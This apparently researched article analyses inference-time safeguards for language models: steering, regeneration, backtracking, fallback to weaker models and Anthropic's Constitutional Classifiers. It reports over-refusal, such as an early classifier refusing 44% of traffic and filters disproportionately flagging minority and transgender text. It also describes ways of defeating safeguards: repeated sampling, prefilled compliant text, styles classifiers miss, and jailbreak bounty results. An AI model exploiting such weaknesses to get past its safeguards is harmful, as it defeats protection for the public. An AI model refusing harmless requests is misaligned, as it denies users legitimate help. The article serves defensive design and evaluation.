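Raising the share of harmless responses to 93.5% meant allowing the filter to disturb up to 45% of safe responses. Disturbing a response doesn't necessarily make it worse. The drop in helpfulness from 50% to 45% is within the margin of error. The judge also counted compliance with harmful requests as helpful, so part of any drop would be desirable.

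The safety scores may be too high, because the language model that graded the responses had also labelled the classifier's training data. The researchers agreed with its grades in 256 of 280 cases. The prompts also came from fixed datasets, not from attackers adapting to the filter. Even an attacker with no special skill can repeat a request. If each attempt had an independent 6.5% chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one of ten would succeed about half the time.

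Steering can change the subject of a response. Asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the unsteered model began to give advice on planning a theft, while the steered model offered tips for people interested in appraising or collecting jewellery. In another case, steering made the response less safe. The unsteered model declined to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail and suggested learning about its history. When the filter changed a word in the refusal, the model went on to describe the device "for educational purposes". The filter improves safety on average, but it can't guarantee that a particular response will be safer.

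### Adding a vector to the model's internal states

*Activation steering* works on the numbers inside the model and leaves the token probabilities to follow. To make refusals more likely, researchers record the model's activations on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers. They average each group and subtract the second average from the first, which gives a vector **r** pointing towards refusal. As *AlphaSteer* (2025) sets out, the system then adds this vector to the activations **h** at selected layers while the model runs:

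**h** + λ**r**

The addition takes hardly any time and needs no solver or repeated sampling. But it only pushes in one direction and doesn't calculate where each token leads. If λ is too small, harmful requests get through, and if it is too large, the model may refuse harmless ones.

The vector changes activations that the model also uses for other tasks, so it can affect unrelated abilities. Researchers often measure this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports changes on MMLU and a trivia test that were typically below 5%. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method kept Llama-3.3-70B within about three points of its unsteered MMLU score. Another, meant to correct only tokens whose activations looked dishonest, lost 16 points because it mistook neutral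 tokens for dishonest ones and corrected them too. These false positives made the model worse at the exam, whereas a false positive from a text filter would have blocked a sentence.

Steering a model for one purpose can also make it less safe. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* links steering to a higher success rate for jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. According to *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), vectors added for harmless purposes can interfere with the activations that produce refusals. An operator who adds a vector for politeness should therefore repeat the safety tests as well as the politeness tests.

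### Damage to text by and about minorities

A steering method that relies on a classifier takes on the classifier's biases. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by measuring its *perplexity* on harmless tweets. Perplexity is higher the worse a model predicts a text. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on their White-Aligned equivalents. GeDi, at its strongest tested setting, raised that ratio to almost 400.

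Perplexity on tweets is a weak measure of how well a model answers questions, so Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare steered continuations of 100 tweet openings, half in each dialect, with those of unsteered GPT-2. Steering reduced toxicity, but more than 80% of the raters found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the topic. They preferred GeDi for relevance only half as often when the opening was in African-American English as when it was in the other dialect.

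Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the training labels. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English often mark it as toxic, and abusive comments frequently name the groups they attack. The classifier therefore treats both the dialect and the group names as signs of toxicity, and stronger steering moves the model further away from them. A speaker of the dialect would get vaguer answers rather than a refusal they could complain about.

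Welbl and colleagues found less damage to the writing. Their raters judged texts one at a time, and none of the methods, PPLM included, changed the ratings for grammar, clarity or consistency with the prompt by more than 4%. Xu and colleagues compared texts side by side, which may reveal differences that single ratings miss. The two teams also used different models.

Welbl and colleagues warn against relying on automatic toxicity scores after strong detoxification. People judged most of the texts that still scored above 0.75 to be harmless, and identity terms were especially common among these false positives. An operator who keeps strengthening the steering to lower the score will mostly remove harmless mentions of minorities. Welbl and colleagues also measured larger losses for texts about women and ethnic minorities, but those came from filtering the training data, not from steering.

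Average measures can hide such losses. Welbl and colleagues consider a filter that accepts at least a share ε of the model's outputs. They prove that it raises the loss, the logarithm of perplexity, by at most

−ln(ε) / *n*

per token on a text of *n* tokens. With ε = 1% and *n* = 100, the maximum is 0.046, which is tiny next to their model's normal loss of 2.4. The limit applies even if the filter treats every mention of a female actor as toxic. They warn that similar concerns apply to PPLM. Operators should therefore compare actual outputs for each group instead of relying on an average.

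Later studies show that current classifiers have kept some of these biases. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three of them on web sentences that at least one older filter had already flagged:

| Classifier | Flagged, cisgender mentions | Flagged, transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
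| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The transgender sentences might have contained more real abuse. But two students who reviewed a separate selection of 500 sentences on various subjects would have kept 91.3% of what the classifiers flagged. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models by asking them to rewrite hate speech without the hate. The models refused between 3% and 32% of these requests, more often when the original attacked people for their nationality, religion or politics. Neither study tested steering, so we still don't know how much steering harms these groups on current models.

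If such a bias came from the definition of safety, the bound on unnecessary interventions would not reveal it. The judge that supplied Einbinder and colleagues' labels was instructed to mark any answer with an explicit slur as unsafe, even if the answer condemned the word. A filter trained on those labels would steer a model away from explaining a slur's history, and its statistics would count the intervention as necessary.

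### What an evaluator can see

Steering produces ordinary text, without the placeholder that redaction leaves or the notice that a block leaves, so the reader of the answer about appraising jewellery can't tell whether a filter changed the subject or the model chose it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's statement that the invisible safeguard it first planned for Claude Fable 5 would use methods such as steering vectors.

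Hard constraints are the easiest to detect from outside. A tester can ask the model to repeat a common word a hundred times, and if the word never appears, it is probably banned. If the service reveals token probabilities, the tester can also look for words that should be likely but never show up. Soft steering only shifts probabilities, so a single response can't show that it took place. Even if the steered and unsteered models each answer 1,500 questions, a drop from 80% to 77% correct is only about twice the standard error. Outsiders also usually have no access to the unsteered model.

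Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that companies should pledge not to alter answers through undisclosed interventions that apply only under certain conditions. One worry is that governments could press a company to use the same mechanisms to promote or suppress political speech. If the pledge were public, an employee who discovered a hidden intervention would have clear grounds to report it.

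An operator can also make steering measurable by reporting how many tokens the filter rejected in each response. With value-filtered decoding, a count of zero means the response is exactly what the model would have written by itself, so a tester could score altered and unaltered responses separately. To keep this feedback from attackers, the operator could give the counts only to approved testers, or publish them as totals for each subject.

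## Generating again, with the same model or another

An operator who doesn't want to steer individual tokens can let the model write freely, discard whatever the detector flags and generate another draft. Regeneration works with any model, even one whose token probabilities the operator can't see. However, it takes extra time, and with each new draft there is another risk that the detector will miss something.

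### Drawing until a draft passes

In the simplest version, called *rejection sampling* in statistics, the model writes complete drafts until one passes the classifier. With a perfect classifier, this produces the ideal distribution for steering.

To see why, let *s* be the share of drafts that are safe. A particular safe response *w* can appear as the first draft, with probability *P*(*w*). It can also appear as the second draft after an unsafe first one, with probability (1 − *s*) × *P*(*w*), or as the third after two unsafe ones, and so on. The total is

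*P*(*w*) × (1 + (1 − *s*) + (1 − *s*)² + …) = *P*(*w*) / *s*

This is the formula for the ideal distribution, because *s* is the same as *P*(safe).

The average number of drafts is 1/*s*. For an ordinary prompt where 99% of drafts are safe, that is 1.01. In the A/B example, where 19% are safe, it is about 5.3, so at 50 tokens a second, a user would wait an average of 105 seconds instead of 20 for a 1,000-token response. The operator can shorten the wait by generating several drafts at once, or by using a streaming detector to abandon bad drafts early.

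### Why retries need a cap

Real classifiers make mistakes, and retries multiply them. Suppose 81% of the drafts for some prompt are unsafe. The classifier misses 5% of the unsafe drafts and wrongly rejects 1% of the safe ones. A single draft then has three possible outcomes:

- It is unsafe and passes: 0.81 × 0.05 = 4.05%.
- It is safe and passes: 0.19 × 0.99 = 18.81%.
- The classifier rejects it: the remaining 77.14%.

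An operator who blocks the response after one rejected draft delivers unsafe text on about 4.1% of these requests. If the operator redraws until something passes, every request ends in one of the first two outcomes, and the unsafe share is

0.0405 / (0.0405 + 0.1881) ≈ 17.7%

The classifier is no worse than before, but it now judges 4.4 drafts per request on average. A cap on the number of drafts gives results in between:

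| Maximum drafts | Unsafe text delivered | Safe text delivered | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 18.8% | 77.1% |
| 2 | 7.2% | 33.3% | 59.5% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 44.5% | 45.9% |
| 5 | 12.9% | 59.8% | 27.3% |
| No limit | 17.7% | 82.3% | 0% |

In every row, 17.7% of the *delivered* responses are unsafe. The cap only changes how often a request produces a response. An attacker can get around it by sending the prompt again, so it helps most when the operator also watches for repeated requests. Manual attempts leave a series of flagged requests in the operator's records, whereas automatic retries give the attacker extra attempts within a single request.

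For ordinary prompts, retries add almost no risk. If 1% of drafts are unsafe, moving from a single draft to unlimited retries raises the share of requests that receive unsafe text from 0.050% to 0.051%. The operator therefore wants to retry ordinary prompts and give up on attacks, and rejections help tell them apart. Suppose one prompt in 100 is an attack like the one above, and the rest produce 1% unsafe drafts. The classifier rejects 77% of drafts for the attack but only 1.9% for the others. The probability that the prompt is an attack is about 29% after one rejection and 94% after two. One retry is enough for nearly all ordinary users, and a third draft would mostly go to attackers.

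This calculation assumes that the classifier's errors on different drafts are independent. If the classifier wrongly flags a whole subject, the second draft written for a toxicologist will probably be flagged like the first, and the toxicologist will look like an attacker. The classifier may also consistently miss harm in a certain style, such as a story or a list of abbreviations. Without a cap on retries, the model will eventually produce a draft in that style, so the operator is in effect running an automated search for harmful drafts that the classifier misses.

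### Going back to the start of a phrase

*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out that starting over is wasteful if the model has written several pages and only one sentence is toxic. With backtracking, the designer has to decide how far back to go and what to change so the model doesn't write the same thing again.

Both decisions are easy for a banned phrase, because the software can identify where the phrase begins. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) used backtracking to remove the clichés that language models overuse, such as the name Elara, which appeared in one model's stories about 85,000 times as often as in human writing. After a complete banned phrase appears, the software returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again.

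Token bans also block harmless words that share a token with a banned one. Paech and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B write 1,000 creative pieces with each method, and GPT-5 graded their quality out of 100. The unrestricted model scored about 68. With 8,000 banned patterns, token bans reduced the score to 28, and the text became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. Backtracking removed all the banned patterns and scored slightly higher than the unrestricted model.

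These texts were fiction and the graders judged style, so the experiment provides little evidence about safety. But it is good evidence that judging a complete phrase and then going back harms the writing much less than forbidding tokens in advance. Going back reduced throughput by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000, because the software sometimes had to do it hundreds of times in one text. A safety detector should trigger far less often on ordinary traffic.

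The method also has a setting that would be a loophole in a safeguard. The software multiplies the probability of the phrase's first token by

10^(−10*s*)

where *s* here is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. Suppose "tapestry" is on the list with a strength of 0.2, and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. The model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 99% and the next best word, "Mural", 0.05%. The ban lowers "Tapestry" to 0.99%, but that is still 20 times as likely as "Mural", so the software lets it through. This is sensible for clichés, which a user may really need. With a slur or a dangerous instruction, a user could defeat the ban by wording the request so that no other continuation is plausible. A safeguard would need the full strength of 1, even if the sentence then turns out oddly.

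### Models that retract their own text

Most harm doesn't have such an obvious first token. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) by always going back to the beginning. They trained a model to write a reset token when its partial response is unsafe, and then write a new response. The software then deletes everything up to that token. The first response stays in the model's context while it writes the second, which may help it avoid the same mistake, whereas in plain rejection sampling each draft starts without any trace of the previous one. They allowed one reset per response and found that the second attempt was almost always safe. But a user reading the response as it streams will already have seen the first attempt.

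*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) trained models to delete only the harmful part of their output. The model writes one token that names the type of violation and another that means "backtrack by *x* tokens", with a specific number for *x*. The software removes that many tokens from the output, and the model continues. The deleted text stays in the model's context, as in the earlier method. An operator who streams the output needs to buffer the text until the model has had a chance to retract it.

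The first stage of training used 300,000 examples. To make each one, the researchers took a good answer and inserted a harmful passage at a random but plausible place. They therefore knew exactly how much the model should delete and how it should go on. In the second stage, the model wrote its own responses, and a language model acting as critic determined the reward:

| What the model did | Reward |
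|---|---|
| Wrote a safe response without backtracking | +1 |
| Wrote harmful text and left it in | −1 |
| Retracted harmful text and continued safely and usefully | +1 |
| Retracted harmful text but continued badly or harmfully | −0.2 |
| Retracted harmless text | −0.5 |

A model gets the same reward for retracting harmful text as for never writing it, so these rewards do little to discourage harmful drafts. On harmful requests from a public collection of chats, attacks succeeded 24% of the time against the original model and 1% of the time against the trained one. When Sel and colleagues prevented the trained model from writing its backtracking tokens, the rate rose to 18%. Most of the protection thus came from deleting harmful text after the model had written it, which is consistent with the rewards. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computer can read the deleted passages or disable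 backtracking. An operator who hosts the model has to keep the raw output away from users, including in logs and debugging tools.

The method held up well against attackers without that access. One type of attack places malicious material after a harmless beginning, to get past safety training that mainly affects the first few words of a response. It succeeded 68% to 81% of the time against the original models and 3% to 7% of the time against the trained ones. In another test, attackers searched automatically for a string of characters that would elicit harmful text and suppress the backtracking tokens. They succeeded 4.7% of the time on one set of requests, the same rate as when they didn't try to suppress the tokens. Scores on four tests of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed within 0.3 points of the original.

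There is less evidence on false positives. The critic identified violations with about 98% accuracy, but all 100 examples in that check contained one, so the figure doesn't show how often it flags harmless text. The unchanged exam scores suggest that unnecessary deletions are rare in exam answers, but not whether they are also rare in answers about medicine or slurs, where a detector is more likely to make mistakes.

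### Rolling back a buffer

An operator can also backtrack without retraining the model. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate safety classifier and a buffer that holds back 40 tokens. The classifier checks the text every 20 tokens. If it flags something, the software clears the buffer, restores the model's internal state to where the buffer began and has the model generate again, up to five times.

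One experiment tested several ways of refilling the buffer, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a dataset of safety-test prompts. Without any safeguard, 12.3% of the responses were harmful according to an automatic grader. Another model compared the quality of each response with that of GPT-4o's response.

| After each rollback | Harmful responses | Preferred to GPT-4o | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
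| Sample again as usual | 10.1% | 58.3% | 66 tokens |
| Begin the new text with an apology | 6.1% | 55.2% | 54 tokens |
| Ask the model to criticise its text | 5.8% | 54.7% | 58 tokens |
| Ask for a criticism that begins with an apology | 4.5% | 56.0% | 57 tokens |

Regenerating the same 40 tokens up to five times removed less than a fifth of the harmful responses, probably because the text before the buffer stays. If that text ends with "Sure, here is how to do it", most continuations will be harmful, however often the model tries. The apology works better because it changes the direction of the response. It also becomes part of the response, so the user sees an answer that suddenly turns into "oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This reads oddly, but it lets an outside tester see where the safeguard acted.

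Going further back before regenerating reduced harmful responses more than adding retries did. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of retries with a short buffer, the share of harmful responses levelled off at around 4.5%. With longer buffers it fell to about 1%, with an average wait of 120 tokens, or 2.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. An operator with a fixed amount of time for each response should therefore lengthen the buffer before adding retries.

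The experiment also shows the advantage of intervening only after a flag. Hu and colleagues tried a steering method that lowers the probability of tokens favoured by an uncensored version of the model. Applied at full strength to every token, it reduced harmful responses to 6.6%, but the judge almost never preferred the steered responses to GPT-4o's. When the system applied the same steering only after a rollback, 4.6% of responses were harmful and the judge preferred the system's response to GPT-4o's 49.6% of the time. Most responses never triggered the steering, so it couldn't reduce their quality.

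### Rewriting one claim at a time

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) backtracks to the start of the latest claim, which is roughly a sentence. It treats a claim as complete when the model gives a high enough probability to a full stop or a line break. A safety classifier then checks the text, and if it flags the text as unsafe, the model rewrites the claim. If the model is stuck at the same point for too long, the software disturbs the model's stored internal states, for example by adding random noise, to get a different continuation.

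Kang and colleagues compared rewriting claims with generating ten complete responses and picking the one the classifier rated safest. Picking from ten took more than 40 seconds per request, while rewriting took about seven, or under five when the classifier reused its earlier calculations. Rewriting also produced a lower average risk score.

However, the risk score came from the same kind of safety classifier that controls the rewriting. A harmful claim that the classifier misses counts as safe, and rewriting until a claim passes favours such claims. The same limitation applies to the paper's statistical guarantee, which calculates an upper limit on the average risk score from results on sample prompts. For example, if 300 sample prompts all produced responses with a score of zero, the limit would be about 1% at 95% confidence. This limit applies to the classifier's scores for responses to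 similar prompts, and the true rate of harm may be higher.

The paper also contains a theorem that claim-by-claim rewriting, without the added noise, reproduces the model's distribution over safe responses, as full rejection sampling does. This is wrong. In the A/B example, opening A passes the check, so the system rewrites only what comes after it, and 90% of responses still begin with A instead of the ideal 47%. The proof multiplies the probability of every safe response by the same factor, 1/*P*(safe). Rewriting actually multiplies the probability of each passing claim by one over the chance that a claim passes *at that point*. That chance is 10% after A and 100% after B.

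Backtracking therefore has the same weakness as masking. An operator could reduce the problem by going back further after each failure, first to the start of the sentence, then of the paragraph, and finally of the response. The operator would still need to cap the total number of attempts.

### Why a second model can do better

Sometimes the prompt itself makes a model likely to write something harmful, and a different model may respond better. Take the earlier prompt with 81% unsafe drafts, and suppose that after one rejection the request goes to a second model, whose drafts are unsafe only 20% of the time. If the same classifier checks both models and a second rejection leads to a block, the results are:

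| Arrangement | Unsafe text delivered | Safe text delivered | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw from the same model without limit | 17.7% | 82.3% | 0% |
| One draft, then one from the second model | 4.8% | 79.9% | 15.3% |

The second arrangement produces nearly as many safe responses with about a quarter of the leakage. If the second model is also less capable, the leaked content is less useful to an attacker.

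This is the reasoning behind the fallback that Anthropic introduced with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The company considers Fable's abilities in hacking and biology dangerous enough to need a very broad filter. At launch, Anthropic argued that an answer from Claude Opus 4.8 was "a far better experience than an outright refusal". With the fallback, a false positive gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of none, so the operator can tolerate more false positives. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. The classifiers deliberately flag many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches only harmless material.

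When a blocked request falls back to a second model, the user gets only what that model would have given them anyway. If the second model can also do the task, the protection depends on that model's own safeguards. Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic took the model offline until July 1. Its tests showed that Opus 4.8 and several other less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that stops the technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

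For the same reason, falling back to a weaker model is of little use when the harm requires no special ability. For example, a weaker model can reveal a neighbour's phone number just as well.

### Which requests change models

Anthropic later extended the arrangement to newer Opus models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and the corresponding page for Fable 5 and 5.1 list different routes for different subjects:

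| Requested model | Offensive cybersecurity | Higher-risk biology | Some work on frontier language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |

Routing depends on each model's abilities. Opus 5 answers biology questions itself, under safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8, because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that cause the most concern. Opus 5.5 is better at biology, so it passes these questions to Opus 5.

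Distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train a competitor, is an exception. When someone tries to extract the internal reasoning of Opus 5 or 5.5, Anthropic blocks the request without passing it to another model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* recommends no second model for such requests and advises developers to change the prompt.

The classifiers check the model's entire input, including files, search results and stored memories, so a web page that the user never opened can trigger a flag. Asking the same model again rarely helps, because the text that triggered the flag is still in the input. Anthropic warns developers that a second attempt usually leads to another refusal.

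### The switch in the middle of a response

The classifier can flag a request before the first model has written anything, in which case the second model answers it. If the flag comes partway through the response, the result depends on whether the developer is streaming.

Suppose a user asks for help with a network program, and the classifier flags the response after Fable has written 300 tokens. In streaming mode, those tokens stay on the screen, the software inserts a marker, and the second model continues from the partial text. Without streaming, neither the developer nor the second model receives those tokens, and the second model answers from the beginning.

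Streaming avoids a visible interruption, but anything harmful in the first 300 tokens has already reached the user. The partial text may also influence the second model. Attackers sometimes write the beginning of a compliant answer for a model because models tend to continue existing text. In this case, the safeguard itself gives the second model a partial answer, written by a more capable model. Operators who stream should therefore test the second model on partial answers as well as on fresh requests.

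Anthropic tells developers who don't use fallback to discard the partial text of a refused response, but fallback on a stream keeps that text as the beginning of a valid answer. Keeping the text is more convenient, but it makes sense only if the classifier usually reacts before the harmful part begins.

### How long the second model stays

In Anthropic's apps, users see a notice that the model has changed, and a label shows which model wrote the response. The conversation stays with the second model unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the flag again, because the original message is still in the conversation.

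Developers have to turn fallback on. They can let Anthropic choose the second model or list up to three of their own, which the system tries in order. For about an hour after a fallback, the system sends later requests in that conversation straight to the model that answered. This avoids an attempt that would probably fail. But it also means that a flag on one request affects the rest of the conversation, so a false positive can lower the quality of later answers, even to unrelated questions.

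Because the switch persists, a tester who counts markers will underestimate how many answers came from the second model. Only the response in which the switch happens contains a marker, which names both models and the reason. Later responses don't have one, because no model declined anything. Testers should therefore check the model name recorded with each response. Developers who haven't turned fallback on can miss refusals, since the interface reports them as successful requests and an ordinary error monitor won't detect them.

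Anthropic also uses its prices to discourage probing. When a classifier stops a request before the model writes anything, Anthropic still charges the developer if the request was about biology, frontier model development or extracting the model's reasoning. Anthropic says these are the categories with few false positives. It doesn't charge for these refusals in cybersecurity, where honest users would more often pay for the classifier's mistakes.

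### How users experienced fallback

At launch, under 5% of sessions had a fallback on average, but the rate varied widely between users. Anthropic had set the filter to divert most biology and chemistry requests, so a biologist could expect a fallback in almost every session, while someone planning a holiday might never see one. A reporter for Understanding AI triggered a switch to the weaker model by asking "What is protein?" Within days, Fable answered the same question normally.

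In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a new classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the rules that define harmful biology, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained the classifier on them. Users could ask Fable about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

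The notice at least tells these users why an answer is weaker than they expected. Without one, they may suspect the company has degraded the model. According to Fortune, Anthropic had faced such complaints earlier in 2026, when developers said unannounced changes to its programming tool Claude Code had made it perform worse.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI has used a similar arrangement in its programming tool Codex. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), classifiers checked for suspicious cyber activity and rerouted flagged requests to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in that area. Users saw a notice and could report mistakes.

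With some versions of the later GPT-5.6, requests involving cybersecurity or biology may need additional safety checks, which take time. OpenAI shows the user a message that offers to retry with a faster model and warns that it may handle complex requests less well. The user can accept or wait for the stronger model. Whether the message appears depends partly on recent activity in the user's account, so two people who send the same request may get different treatment.

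## Blocking the whole response

A fallback still gives the user an answer, so the safeguard has to block the whole response when no model should write one. Blocking suits harm that is spread over a whole answer, as in a dangerous procedure, and it doesn't require the detector to locate the harm.

Blocking a whole response also removes its harmless text. More than half the sentences in FineHarm's harmful responses were harmless, so even a correct block usually discards something useful, and a false positive discards an entire answer the user should have received. An operator who blocks whole responses therefore needs a detector that is rarely wrong. Anthropic has described in detail how it built one.

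### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop *universal jailbreaks*, prompting strategies that extract detailed answers to nearly every dangerous question in a field. Their main concern was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A novice trying to build one would need reliable answers to many questions, because a single wrong or missing step could ruin the attempt.

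Even an imperfect block can help a lot when the harm requires many steps. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step, the figure that Sharma and colleagues took from their most successful tester. The chance of getting all ten steps of a procedure is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets only one try at each, so an attacker who can keep trying will do better.

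The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that describe permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes sample conversations for each rule, and software translates and rewords them so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in many forms. When a new danger appears, the company can edit the rules and generate new training data. In the 2025 system, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the response.

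The response classifier predicts at every token whether the full response is harmful, and the system stops the response if the score crosses a threshold. Because a stop is final, a single high score does as much damage as a hundred. Sharma and colleagues took this into account by training the classifier on a mixture of two scores:

(1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 when training is three-quarters complete. From then on, one spike in a harmless response counts as an error for the rest of that response, as it would in live use.

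To test an early version, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs programs that reward outsiders for finding security flaws. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000 per jailbreak. A language model graded each answer against a list of details that a model without safeguards would provide. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the average answer from a model without safeguards.

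None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When answers had to match the unguarded model's level of detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. Sharma and colleagues suspect that many high-scoring answers were less useful to an attacker than their scores imply. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty program had found one universal jailbreak.

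The test also exposed a programming error outside the classifiers that let participants receive up to 128 tokens, about a paragraph of text, after a classifier had flagged a response. This briefly made one attack look like a universal jailbreak. Operators therefore need to test whether the system stops flagged responses in time, as well as whether the classifier flags the right ones.

This early version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and trained new classifiers for chemical weapons only. In automated tests, the success rate of jailbreak attempts fell from 86% without the classifiers to under 5% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers increased compute use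 by 23.7%.

The 0.38% figure applies to a narrow set of rules. With the original rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. False positives also rose more noticeably on chemistry questions.

### Reading the request and the response together

A response can look harmless to someone who hasn't seen the request. The 2025 system judged requests and responses separately, and further testing showed that attackers could exploit this. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the request classifier with an *exchange classifier*, which first judges the request alone, then judges it together with the response as the model writes it. In their test, this classifier replaced both the request classifier and the response classifier.

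Paid outsiders again attacked both designs, this time trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail the unguarded model gave. The older design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries (1.9 per 100,000), and the exchange classifier had two in 226,000 (0.9 per 100,000).

The failure rate roughly halved, but the numbers are small. If both designs were equally robust and the 15 failures fell at random among the queries, the exchange classifier would do at least this well about a quarter of the time. Attack times also favour the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions at half detail, and they took 27 hours on average to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours to find.

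The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the older design because a larger model now read every response.

### Escalating before refusing

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front. It reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier, which decides whether to refuse. The cheap classifier was about a third the size of the strong one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If running the strong classifier on everything costs 1, the two stages together cost about

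1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The first stage accounts for most of the total compute. The final version replaces it with a probe, which uses almost no compute and escalated 5.5% of traffic. The total therefore falls to about 0.055, an eighth of its previous value, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

The probe also contributes to the final verdict. For an escalated exchange, the system combines the two scores:

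0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The table compares all four designs, with compute relative to the oldest:

| Design | Serious failures / queries | Failures per 100,000 queries | Production traffic refused | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 13 / 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100% |
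| Exchange classifier | 2 / 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 / 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 / 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The refusal rate for the final version comes from a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The system ran as a shadow deployment, which records what a safeguard would do without letting it act. Some of the requests it would have refused were probably harmful, so the false positive rate may be lower than 0.05%.

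In the table, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% for the older design to 0.05% for the final one, though the two middle designs refused less than the final one. Anthropic reports an 87% drop by comparing 0.05% with the first system's 0.38%, but those two figures come from different traffic and different rules. The clearest improvement is in compute. The safety figures also have limits, since experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without a probe, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

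A flag that only escalates an exchange can be wrong far more often than one that triggers a refusal. The system refused about one of every 110 exchanges that the probe escalated. If the probe had blocked responses by itself at the same threshold, it would have refused more than one request in 20. A false positive from the probe uses a little compute but doesn't deny the user an answer, so the operator can set the threshold low.

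The first stage also needs a low threshold, because the second stage checks only the exchanges that the first escalates. If the probe escalates 99% of harmful exchanges and the second stage catches 95% of those, the system catches 94%. Even a perfect second stage could only raise this to 99%. An operator should therefore set the first stage to miss as few harmful exchanges as possible and rely on the second stage to filter out false positives.

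After the first flag, a system could escalate without a second classifier by lengthening the hold-back buffer for that response or, if the user can wait, sending it to a human reviewer. But if the response is streaming with no buffer, the user keeps receiving text while the second check runs.

### How rare errors stop long tasks

A false positive rate of 0.05% means that a person who sends ten requests a day gets a wrong refusal about once every six or seven months. An agent working through a long task may send hundreds of requests in an hour, and one block can stop the whole task. These errors add up over requests as errors on individual tokens do over a response. At 0.05% per request, a block would interrupt about 9.5% of 200-request runs if the errors were independent (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰). The following table compares 0.05% with 0.38% on the same assumption, treating both as rates per request:

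| Requests in the run | Runs stopped at 0.05% | Runs stopped at 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0% | 7.3% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 98% |

To stop only 1% of 200-request runs, the classifier could wrongly block no more than about one request in 20,000.

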